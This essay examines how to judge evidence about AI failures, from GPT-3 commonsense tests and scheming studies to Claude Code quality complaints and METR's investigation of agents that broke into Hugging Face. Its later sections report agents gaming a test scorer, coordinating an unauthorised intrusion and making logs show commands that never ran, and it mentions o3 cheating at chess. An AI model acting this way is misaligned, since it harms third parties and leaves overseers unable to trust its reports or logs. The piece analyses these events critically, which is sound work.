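A tester who gets an agent to delete a folder on the 250th attempt, or after planting an instruction to free up space, has proved that the agent can do it. That may be a good reason to block the command, but the result doesn't show how often customers lose folders. Readers can't begin to estimate that rate unless the tester also publishes the 249 failed attempts.

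Marcus and Davis (2020) chose their examples in a way that made it impossible to calculate a failure rate for GPT-3, and they were open about it. They said OpenAI's lack of openness had limited them to a small sample. The company had refused them access, and a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the prompts for them. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) lists all 157 tests, with 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. They had first tried the prompts on AI Dungeon, a game that used a version of GPT-3, and dropped those that got reasonable answers, without recording how many. They rightly call the totals "essentially meaningless". The failures happened, but the number of prompts tried to find them is unknown.

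They ran nearly every prompt both at temperature zero and at a higher setting. A contributor to *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that at zero the model can give a wrong answer every time, even if it is nearly always right at other settings. For example, if one wrong answer has a probability of 20% and ten phrasings of the right answer have 8% each, the model will always give the wrong answer at temperature zero but will be right 80% of the time with ordinary sampling. A failure that recurs on every run may therefore reflect the temperature setting more than the model.

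Two years later, in *My Bet* (2022), Scott Alexander argued that larger models would fix such mistakes. He reran six of the failed prompts on a newer GPT-3 and got four right answers, one questionable and one wrong. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, objected that retesting only past failures can reveal improvement but not decline. Chance alone would also produce some apparent improvement. If the old failures had been pure bad luck, an unchanged model with its 2020 success rate of 45% would get at least four of the six right about a quarter of the time.

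Davis and Marcus then reran 80 examples, including the ones GPT-3 had passed. It succeeded on 50% of them, against 45% in 2020, a difference that could easily be due to chance with samples of this size. It also failed a question it had passed in 2020. Asked how many frogs are on a log if two of six leave and three join, it had correctly answered seven, but in 2022 it answered five. Davis and Marcus agreed that the answers had become less bizarre. Later models can answer these questions easily, which supports Alexander's forecast but doesn't make his six prompts a fair test.

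### Washoe's water bird

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), written at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, is the most sustained criticism of anecdotes about AI behaviour. It compares research on scheming, meaning the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people did not intend, to the attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. When a chimpanzee called Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and people took this as evidence that she could combine words creatively. But the researchers did not work out how often such combinations would occur by chance. Enthusiasm collapsed after the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs they hoped to see.

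Summerfield and colleagues see the same weakness in the well-known story that GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to block bots) and pretended to be blind. The story came from OpenAI's system card. People who retell it often leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the browser for the model. The full prompts and transcript are not public, so outsiders can't check how much encouragement the model got.

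Counting alone would not fix this, because the result depends on what the researcher counts. In one study of models playing chess against a strong program, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position of the pieces in 74% of games, and Summerfield and colleagues accept that this supports the claim that it often cheats. But the study also counted unexpected moves as hacks, on the theory that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, when such moves may simply be bad ones. Summerfield and colleagues recommend that researchers report how often a behaviour occurred and under what circumstances, and compare it with a suitable control. For instance, if a model wavers when its instructions conflict over whether to shut down, a researcher could test whether it wavers just as much when they conflict over which dessert to recommend.

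They also answer objections they expect from other researchers, including that anecdotes are good enough for someone worried about the worst case. They reply that when a tennis player calls a good serve out, it could be cheating or a mistake, and only a pattern of bad calls can show which. This is a good answer if the question is what the model tends to do, but less so if the question is whether to take precautions, because one confirmed case can be enough for that. The maintainers of other software libraries didn't need to know how often agents do this to learn something useful from the one that attacked Scott Shambaugh.

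Another objection is that evidence of catastrophic behaviour should be held to a lower standard. Summerfield and colleagues answer that people should not judge evidence by how important its consequences would be. That seems right, and it is compatible with caution, since people buy fire insurance without believing that their house will burn down. They are more sympathetic to the objection that AI develops too fast for slow science. They agree that early, rougher reports are sometimes justified, but think researchers have gone too far in that direction.

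Their own case has a similar gap. They give examples of studies without proper controls and say that the criticisms don't apply to every paper, but they don't count how many papers have each fault. They were also writing about laboratory scenarios and the models of 2024 and early 2025. In reports from ordinary use, no experimenter has set up a leading scenario, but their demand for a rate still applies. It is harder to meet because no one has a list of the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

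### When the repeater gets the blame

When a report fails to reproduce, the person who made it can always say that the tester did the test wrong. The sociologist Harry Collins found a general problem in this while studying physicists. In 1969 Joseph Weber announced that his detectors, large aluminium bars, had picked up gravitational waves. Other groups built detectors and found nothing, and Weber could reply that theirs weren't good enough. To learn whether a detector was good, physicists needed to know whether it picked up waves when waves were present, but they disagreed about whether waves were present.

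In *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, Collins (2016) traces the argument to a paper he published in 1975. He later named the argument the experimenter's regress. According to *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* (Perovic, 2017), Collins thinks that scientists escape the circle only through an agreement from outside the experiments. The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin replied that they can escape it by calibration, testing an instrument on something already known.

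Franklin's best evidence is the Weber case itself. The critics fed pulses of known energy into their bars and confirmed that the bars registered them. Weber's method of analysis was worse at finding such pulses than theirs. He answered that real waves might have a different shape, so calibration did not force him to concede. But critics also found plain mistakes, such as his matching of signals from two laboratories whose records were four hours apart. Franklin seems to have the better argument in practice, even if Collins is right that no single test compelled agreement. The gravitational waves that physicists first detected in 2015 were far too weak for Weber's bars to have picked up.

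The same circular argument appears in AI disputes. A provider says a failure doesn't reproduce, and the user says the provider used the wrong settings. Or a user shows a failure, and defenders of the model say the prompt was poor. Gwern's remark that "the failure was mine" was an honest report of his experience, but as a general rule it would make every failure the prompter's fault, and then no result could count against a model.

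Calibration can help here too, as planted faults do in a blind audit. Before testing for an unwanted deletion, a tester can check whether the setup detects a failure known to occur, for example by running an older model that deletes files at a known rate. The two sides can also agree on the prompt, the files, the number of runs and the definition of failure before anyone sees a result. A user who has approved the setup will find it harder to call it unfair afterwards. The user can still raise Weber's objection, since the real failure may differ from the known one, but would then have to say how it differs, which would give the tester something new to try.

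### Cases that nobody can rerun

Sometimes a failure can't be reproduced because the model is gone, the session is lost, or the failure destroyed the conditions that led to it. Doctors have long faced this problem with drugs. If a patient comes out in a rash after taking a new medicine, nobody can go back and see what would have happened without it. Drug-safety specialists therefore ask when the rash appeared, what else could have caused it, whether it faded when the patient stopped the drug (a dechallenge), and whether it came back when they started again (a rechallenge).

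In 1981 Cláudio Naranjo and colleagues turned these questions into a score. An unknown answer counts as zero. A total of 9 or more means the drug definitely caused the reaction, 5 to 8 means it probably did, 1 to 4 means it possibly did, and 0 or less means the link is doubtful. The last column of the table lists possible counterparts for an AI failure, where the suspected cause may be a model, a harness or a line of instructions.

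| Question about the drug | Yes | No | Counterpart in an AI failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there earlier conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 | Confirmed cases with the same suspect |
| Did the reaction follow the drug? | +2 | −1 | The damage appeared after the suspect came into use |
| Did it improve after stopping? | +1 | 0 | The failures ended when the user removed the suspect |
| Did it return after restarting? | +2 | −1 | They came back when the user restored it |
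| Could other causes explain it? | −1 | +2 | Another person's instruction, or a software bug |
| Did it return with a placebo? | −1 | +1 | A harmless substitute produced the same failure |
| Was the drug at a toxic level in the body? | +1 | 0 | None |
| Did it vary with the dose? | +1 | 0 | More failures in longer sessions |
| Had the patient reacted to similar drugs before? | +1 | 0 | The same failure in the user's earlier projects |
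| Did objective evidence confirm the reaction? | +1 | 0 | A log or a saved change in the code |

The claim that Claude's agents, rather than anyone at Keeper, introduced the rule against skin-tone preferences scores four points, or "possible". Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude gets attached to rules of its own making arguably adds one point, the rule's appearance after the agents started work adds two, and the commit adds one. A different agent used the rule again in November, but this isn't a real rechallenge because that agent adopted an existing rule. The score is more useful as a list of what to look for next than as a verdict. For example, if the full logs ruled out a human instruction, it would rise to six, or "probable".

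Sometimes a single report is enough without any scoring. Jeffrey Aronson and Manfred Hauben argued in the BMJ in 2006 that some anecdotes provide definitive evidence, for example when doctors find the drug itself in the damaged tissue. A session log that shows an agent issuing a delete command, with a matching record at the database host, comes close to that standard as evidence of what deleted the data.

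The analogy has limits. Naranjo's points are not probabilities, and nobody has checked them against AI failures whose causes are known. A provider may also change its product between the failure and the investigation, whereas a drug's composition stays the same from month to month. An investigator learns little about a rare failure by stopping and restarting use of a model. If an agent deletes a folder once in 200 sessions, a user who switches models will almost certainly not see the problem the next day, whether or not the first model was at fault. Doctors have the same difficulty with one-off events such as strokes. The method works best for persistent failures, such as an agent adding the same unwanted check to every file.

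In other respects, AI investigators are better off than doctors. Giving a patient a suspect drug again can be dangerous, and the patient's body may have changed since the first dose. An agent can make the same mistake hundreds of times on a copy of the data without hurting anyone, and each run can start from exactly the same text. This is possible if the user saves the session log, files and settings before trying to repair anything.

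## Complaints that a product has got worse

A user who says a product has got worse is comparing two periods but can usually test only the later one. Providers change their services without notice, and the old version is often gone before anyone thinks to measure it. A single bad transcript can't prove a decline, because the product also gave some bad answers before.

### GPT-4 in 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, was an early attempt to measure whether a model had got worse. They gave the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Its accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%.

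Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that a change in behaviour is different from a loss of capability. Every number in the primality test was prime. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered that a number was prime and the June version nearly always that it wasn't, so the model had swapped one habitual guess for another. The programs failed because the June version put formatting marks around its code, and the test ran those marks too.

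They were right about capability, but a company that fed GPT-4's output straight into other software would still have found its product broken in June. Someone who alleges a decline therefore needs to specify whether the model has become less capable or the product built on it works less well.

### The analysis of 6,852 sessions

In spring 2026 users made the second kind of complaint about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) describes people on several forums trading anecdotes, benchmarks and prompts to work out what had changed. The most detailed complaint was a public fault report that Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD, filed on GitHub on 2 April, according to VibeCodeHQ. She wrote that Claude "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering".

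Her evidence came from the logs of her collaborator Ben Vanik, who posted the analysis as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). The analysis covers 6,852 session files, 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of "thinking", the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. Claude Opus 4.6 did the analysis and wrote the post, which ends with a plea to "give me back my ability to think". The plea is not evidence, but other people could check the figures against the logs.

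| Measure | 30 Jan–12 Feb | 13 Feb–7 Mar | 8–23 Mar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the model had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible reversals ("oh wait") per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The thinking also seemed to get shorter. The median thinking block had about 2,200 characters up to 8 February, 720 in late February and 560 in the first days of March. Between 5 and 12 March the thinking text disappeared from the logs. Vanik could still estimate its length, because each block has a signature that gets longer as the thinking does. In the 7,146 blocks that had both text and a signature, the correlation between their lengths was 0.971.

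Vanik inferred that Anthropic had cut the model's thinking and then hidden it. In *Issue*, a Hacker News discussion of the report, he called the cut a silent limit on subscriptions. He said thinking now varied with the load on Anthropic's servers and had run at about a tenth of its former depth for a month, although his own estimates were about a quarter.

#### How good the measures are

Files read per edit is a sensible measure, since an agent that edits code it hasn't read will break things. But it also depends on the work, because exploring unfamiliar code takes more reading than finishing a feature. Within the "good" period, the weekly figure fell from 21.8 to 6.3, a steeper fall than in any later week, and Vanik was happy with the results.

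The most quoted measure is weaker. Vanik had a script, called a stop hook, that caught phrases such as "should I continue?" and forced the agent to go on. It fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. However, Vanik added each phrase in response to an incident, and the report describes the hook as unnecessary in the good period. If the hook didn't exist in February, it couldn't have fired then. Searching the February logs for the same phrases would give a fair count. The totals are also inconsistent, since the five categories add up to 149 and the daily counts to 176, not 173.

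Vanik also changed how he worked. He ran one to three agents at a time in February and five to ten or more in early March, across ten projects. Requests to the model rose from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March, while he typed about as many prompts as before, so each agent got far less of his attention. This can't explain the drop from 5.2 reads per edit to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, which came before he scaled up. Vanik's agents had merged 191,000 lines of code in a single weekend, and one commenter in the *Issue* thread suspected that the result was now too tangled for any agent to work on, which might explain the drop.

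The report's weakest evidence is for rationing by load. Users had suspected that answers were worse during American business hours, but after early March the estimated thinking was 18% shorter *outside* those hours. The report instead cites increased variation between hours as a sign of rationing. The longest hourly median was 2.6 times the shortest before the text disappeared and 8.8 times afterwards. But the 8.8 depends on a single hour, 1 a.m., which had only 13 blocks. Without that hour and 6 a.m., which had 50, the later ratio is also 2.6.

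### Boris Cherny's reply

Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on 6 April that the March change only hid the model's thinking from the display, to save the time needed to summarise it, and did not affect how much the model thought. The local logs no longer contained the text, so Claude might have mistaken the missing text for a lack of thinking. Vanik's figures support Cherny on the March change, since the median length of thinking was about 560 characters just before it and 600 after. But Vanik had dated the fall in thinking to February, when the logs still contained the text.

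For February, Cherny pointed to "adaptive thinking", which lets the model decide how long to think and became the default with Opus 4.6 on the 9th. He also said that on 3 March Claude Code had lowered its default effort, the setting for how much the model thinks. Users could reverse both changes. Vanik wrote the same afternoon that he had seen the decline with effort at maximum and adaptive thinking off, but he didn't say how long he had used those settings.

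About five hours later Cherny, posting as bcherny, reported on five sessions that another user had sent in. All had run at high effort, so the default effort setting had not caused the failures. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it made things up, including a version number and a list of software packages, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suggested switching adaptive thinking off while the team investigated. One user said this made a huge difference, but another soon posted new failures with adaptive thinking off. Five sessions are too few to show how often the problem occurred, but the provider's own data pointed to a fault that it had not acknowledged in its reply to Laurenzo.

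### The postmortem of 23 April

Anthropic then published a postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traces the complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products.

| Change | In effect | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March–7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Less thinking unless the user changed the setting |
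| Bug that kept deleting earlier thinking | 26 March–10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| System prompt limiting the length of messages | 16–20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

Internal tests showed that lower effort made the model slightly less intelligent and waits much shorter, and Anthropic judged the trade worthwhile. The old setting had sometimes made the model think for so long that the program seemed to freeze. Claude Code announced the new default in a dialog box, and most users kept it, presumably including many who later wondered why the product had changed.

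The bug came from an attempt to save money for users who returned to a session after more than an hour. By then the server has discarded its saved copy of the conversation and must process everything again, so Anthropic decided to delete Claude's old thinking once, when the user returned. Instead, the code deleted it on every later turn, leaving only the latest block. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had done things. Each deletion also prevented the server from reusing its saved copy, which Anthropic believes is why some users hit their usage limits early.

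The faulty code got through human and automated review and several kinds of test. The bug appeared only in sessions that had sat idle, which a short test never produces. Finding the cause took over a week. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One ran only inside Anthropic, and the other, a change in how thinking was displayed, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions.

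The third change was a system prompt instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. Weeks of tests showed no harm. Anthropic found the 3% drop in evaluation scores only when it removed lines of the system prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations.

### Who was right about what

Users who complained that the quality of Claude Code had fallen were right. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded that the complaints were based on real problems in the harness, and Anthropic agrees. People who had told these users to write better prompts were wrong, at least about the period from 4 March.

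Vanik was also broadly right that the trouble involved thinking, because two of the three confirmed faults reduced or discarded it. But hiding the thinking text did not cause the decline, and nobody has confirmed that Anthropic rationed thinking according to load.

The postmortem supports Vanik's logs less than it seems to. His worst full period ran from 8 to 23 March, before the bug existed, and his data ended two weeks before the length limit was introduced. Only the lower default effort could have affected that period, and he says he was using maximum effort. If he used that setting throughout March, none of the three changes explains his main comparison. The bug may have contributed to the results from his last nine days, when his rate of interruptions nearly doubled.

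The drop in mid-February is still unexplained, since all three changes came after it. The postmortem does not discuss adaptive thinking, which was introduced at the right time and which Cherny's five sessions suggest was involved. Vanik's baseline also includes work from before Opus 4.6, so his comparison is partly between two models. The most likely explanation is that adaptive thinking and changes in the work each caused some of the decline, but running old tasks with adaptive thinking on and off would give better evidence than this guess.

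LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) accuses Anthropic of silently degrading the product for seven weeks. "Silently" is partly accurate, but Anthropic announced the lower effort and couldn't have announced a bug it hadn't found. LeadDev's better point is that developers need information during an incident, when they are deciding whether to trust the tool, and a detailed explanation weeks later comes too late for that.

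On motive, Fortune (2026) reported speculation before the postmortem about whether Anthropic could serve all its new customers. Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. It could hardly have repeated that claim after the hidden limits in Claude Fable 5 that June. Even in April, the claim was true only if "models" excludes the settings they run with, because Anthropic had knowingly accepted a small loss of quality to make the product faster and make users' usage limits last longer. That trade-off was intentional, though it was an ordinary product decision and very different from cheating customers.

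The company also said that its API, through which other firms' products use Claude, was unaffected. But one commenter on Hacker News reported the same decline in Opus 4.6 through GitHub's Copilot, which has its own harness. Either Anthropic missed something, or the commenter reported a decline in a product that had not changed, as some users of any popular product very likely will.

### The same pattern in 2025, and at OpenAI

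Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the complaints of August and September 2025 to three overlapping problems in the infrastructure that runs its models. One of them began on 5 August, when the company mistakenly started sending 0.8% of requests for its model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. A routine change on 29 August made this worse, and two days later the share reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of people using Claude Code in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Their later messages were likely to go there too, so some users had repeated problems while others noticed none.

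A second fault occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third involved a shortcut for finding the most likely next fragments of text, which sometimes dropped the most likely one. This could depend on which operations ran before it, or on whether an engineer had turned on debugging tools, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic gave several reasons for its slowness. Its evaluations were noisy, and Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, so those mistakes did not show up in the scores. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. The company promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous tests on the live service. These changes may have helped in 2026, when it could say immediately that the layer that runs the models was working properly. But the new faults were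 in the harness, and users again noticed them before the tests detected them.

OpenAI's best-known case was resolved much faster. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter people and endorse bad ideas, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. The update had done well in OpenAI's tests and in a trial with a small group of users, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. The change reached nearly everyone at once and was obvious in a single conversation, so nobody needed to compare months of logs. OpenAI also still had the old version and could restore it.

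The complaints about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, were harder to resolve. In *Codex is rapidly degrading*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, some users said it was useless for small tasks, while others had a different problem: the program had frozen. OpenAI investigated, and *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported that the Codex team had found several small problems but no single large cause of a steady decline. The team also found changes in behaviour encouraged by new features, such as compaction, which shortens a long conversation to make room for more.

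An outside developer, johnzfitch, later found a problem that he believes the investigation missed. According to the timeline in his *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a security measure that ran before the program started had been in every release since 1 October 2025. He reported the cause, with a way to reproduce the problem, on 8 January 2026, and a fix followed the next day. His account is self-published, but it links to OpenAI's own code and release notes, so readers can check the dates. It does not establish how many of the original complaints this fault explains.

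### Making the complaint testable

The most direct test is to run the same tasks every day and track the score. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* reports that a site called MarginLab has done this for Claude Code, prompted by the 2025 postmortem. The site gives the current release a fixed set of programming problems. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* explains that with 50 problems a day, the score has to move by about 13.8 percentage points before the change is statistically significant. A week's 350 results lower that threshold to 4.8 points, and 1,400 results lower it to 2.3.

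During the dispute in April, a commenter cited this tracker as showing no problem. That was weak evidence that the product had not got worse, because the tracker could have missed all three issues even if it was working perfectly. The length limit lasted four days and lowered scores on one of Anthropic's evaluations by about 3%, too small a drop to show up even in a full week of results. Lower effort reduced scores only slightly on Anthropic's own tests. The bug was triggered when a session sat idle for an hour, which never happens in a benchmark that works straight through each problem. The tracker's builders could add problems that resemble the complaints, such as a long task with a break in the middle.

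Pinned versions help to find the cause. A user who can run last month's harness with today's model, and today's harness with last month's model, should be able to see whether the failures come from the model or the harness. Providers can make this possible by keeping old releases available and giving each model version a dated name. However, a fixed name does not guarantee unchanged service. In August 2025, some requests to Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers while the model's name stayed the same.

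A change log lets users compare the date a problem started with the dates of changes. By November 2026 Anthropic was recording changes to Claude Code as small as which typefaces it should treat as good defaults. The entries that matter most for a complaint are changes to default settings, changes to the system prompt and experiments that reach only some customers. Fortune (2026) reported that in April Anthropic described a change to its plans as a test on about 2% of new sign-ups. In such a test, two people can buy the same product on the same day and get different versions. Vanik also asked for every response to include a count of thinking tokens (the fragments of text a model produces as it thinks), which would have settled part of his dispute without revealing the thinking itself.

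Users' own work is the hardest thing to hold constant. Projects grow, people hand over harder jobs as they gain confidence, and they become less patient. Another commenter in the *Issue* thread counted the swear words in his messages to Claude and found about twice as many per message in the latest week as in the three weeks before. He wrote that either the model or his patience had degraded.

A developer can get round this by using the code history to restore the project as it stood in January and giving today's product the instructions used at the time. Someone who doesn't know which results are old then scores both sets. This removes the effect of the project's growth and most of the effect of mood, but an agent's results vary so much that the comparison needs several dozen tasks to be informative. It also requires the old logs, and Vanik warned that Claude Code deletes them after 20 days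 unless the user changes a setting.

Logs can also separate the users or sessions that a change reached from those it didn't. Logs record times, so anyone who suspected the idle-session bug could have compared turns after an hour's gap with turns in unbroken sessions from the same week. The model, the project and the user's mood would have been much the same in both, so a difference would have pointed to what the harness did after the gap.

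## Outside examination of records the provider holds

Users can learn a lot by comparing their own logs, but the most important records of some failures are on the provider's computers. Outsiders can accept the provider's account, reject it, or ask to see the records. A court can order access, but few disputes get that far. Until an outsider sees the records, the argument tends to be about whether the provider is honest, which is hard to settle.

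### The espionage report

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had disrupted a spying campaign by a group it believed with high confidence was sponsored by the Chinese state. The company said the group had used Claude Code against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for only four to six important decisions in each operation.

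Yann LeCun objected to Anthropic's motives. Security specialists, including Kevin Beaumont, complained more usefully that the report contained no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as server addresses and fingerprints of malicious files, that let other organisations check whether the same intruder has been in their systems.

Companies that withhold indicators usually argue that publishing them would let attackers know what to abandon, or would help people identify the victims. Anthropic did say it had notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The concern about alerting attackers weakens as they move on, and a company can address both concerns by showing the indicators to an outside security firm and letting it publicly confirm the attack.

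Finding the indicators on a victim's network would have confirmed the intrusion, but not whether a person or Claude had chosen each step. The evidence for the 80 to 90% figure was in Claude's session records, and even a reader who had those would need to know what Anthropic counted as a unit of work. In its announcement, Anthropic first claimed thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. Readers could compare the announcement with the longer report but couldn't check either against the session records.

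It seems reasonable to believe that the campaign happened, since victims and governments could have exposed a made-up story. It also seems reasonable to treat the percentage as an estimate by an interested party.

### What makes an examination independent

Giving an outsider access to records doesn't by itself make the result independent. A provider that chooses which transcripts to hand over can mislead the outsider without altering them. Even an honest provider can do this, because its staff will search for the kind of failure they already know about. The outsider therefore needs to know how the provider selected the records and to have some way to test whether the set is complete.

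If the provider can edit the findings, readers need to be told whether it only removed trade secrets or also softened a conclusion, because they can't tell on their own. Investigators also have a reason to avoid embarrassing the provider, since paid ones want to be hired again and unpaid ones may not be invited back. If the investigator can't publish the evidence, readers at least need the terms of the arrangement to know what they are trusting.

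### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a particular software weakness and retrieve a secret string called a flag. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but many found a way to leave messages for each other, and hundreds took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models were involved.

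OpenAI held the transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning (chains of thought). The main outside account of the transcripts is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

OpenAI chose the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. A set chosen that way can show what the attackers did, but not how many of the agents using the message board joined them. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, which overlapped with the first set. It had selected them with a simple text search for agents that used the main board between 7 and 13 July. This was a much better basis for counting, because METR knew the selection rule and could judge what it would miss. The investigators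 also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

The investigators tested completeness by taking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this METR concluded that the agents in its set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. Many transcripts had gaps, however, so they covered only a little over 90% of the activity. The sample was also fairly small, so even if the investigators had traced every message in it, the rule of three would still allow about 3% of all messages to come from agents they had never seen.

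METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 of which took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined. These findings changed the public picture considerably. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that the review had found hundreds of attackers "instead of one or two agents".

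#### The terms

METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the dates and could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed at most thirty verbatim quotations from the chains of thought. It also commented on emphasis and tone, and METR made changes in response.

METR states at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. This gives readers some protection, because METR could have refused to make the statement. In a footnote, METR admits it worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in. It says this worry influenced its judgement during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. The admission is to its credit, and it shows that declining a fee doesn't remove the pressure to stay on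 good terms with companies.

OpenAI had locked away the research model behind most of the attack, so the investigators couldn't run it. They could request data but not look through OpenAI's systems themselves. There was also far too much text for three people to read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One missed a large amount of data for an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An agent's summary also failed to make clear that an attacking agent's innocent description of a malicious code change was deceptive. METR found no case of GPT-5.6 Sol deliberately misleading it, but could not rule this out.

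One reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and asked for the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. The board can compel evidence, and it writes the analysis itself, though it lets manufacturers help establish the facts. The comparison is fair about editing but less fair about access, since OpenAI twice invited the investigators back to fill gaps they had pointed out. METR still wants more access than it got and, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, thinks outside experts should be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

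### Comparing the accounts

Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) doesn't confirm METR's findings, because it is the same joint report on a second website. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, nevertheless counts two independent research firms that published reports. OpenAI's technical report isn't fully separate from the joint report, because OpenAI drew partly on the investigators' work. OpenAI also had the security company CrowdStrike check key findings, but CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI's lawyers and so answered to its client.

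| | METR and Redwood | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main records | Transcripts and messages supplied by OpenAI | Its own transcripts, training records and security logs | Its own platform logs, plus agent logs recovered from an outside machine |
| Who took part | About 700 agents, most of them running the research model | Mainly the research model, with some GPT-5.6 Sol agents | "The agent", in about 17,600 recovered actions |
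| Main aim | Learning how the test was scored | Finding solutions to the test | Stealing solutions to the test |

Hugging Face's records provide the best check on the others, because OpenAI didn't control them. In its technical report, OpenAI says it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files on 20 July. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that the agents had used. The two companies found matching traces in separate records, which is very strong evidence, even without METR, that they were looking at the same event.

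#### What the agents were after

The accounts differ most on motive. In the technical timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face inferred that the whole intrusion was an attempt to steal the test's solutions. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or a related test. This fits both Hugging Face's reading and METR's, since an agent could also search those files for clues about the scoring.

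METR had the chains of thought, which bear more directly on motive. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. Their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so many kept looking for ways to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test never checked how a flag was obtained.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) supports both readings. The company calls looking up solutions "a primary driver" of the incident, but adds that most agents already had the right flag and that many of them kept going because they were worried about the scorer. It also quotes one agent that recognised the attack was probably unauthorised and then wrote "Yet goal solution." METR's explanation seems better for the attack as a whole, because an agent that already has the answer has little reason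 to steal it. But the 700 agents may not all have had the same aim, and a chain of thought is a model's own account of its reasoning, which may not be accurate.

#### Whether the transcripts were sound

The accounts also seem to conflict over tampering. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its set, METR found clear signs that an agent had made the record show one command while a different one ran. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors.

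Both statements could be true if OpenAI meant that no agent had altered a log after it was written. In METR's cases, the log correctly recorded the output the agent received, but the command that appeared to produce it had never run. Someone reading only that part of the transcript would still be misled. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, and the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than people. Even so, anyone who relies on session logs should now consider that the agent might have altered them.

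The message records have a similar weakness. OpenAI copied them on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the software that stored them. METR thinks it unlikely that agents had deleted or changed anything important, but couldn't rule it out.

#### What nobody outside checked

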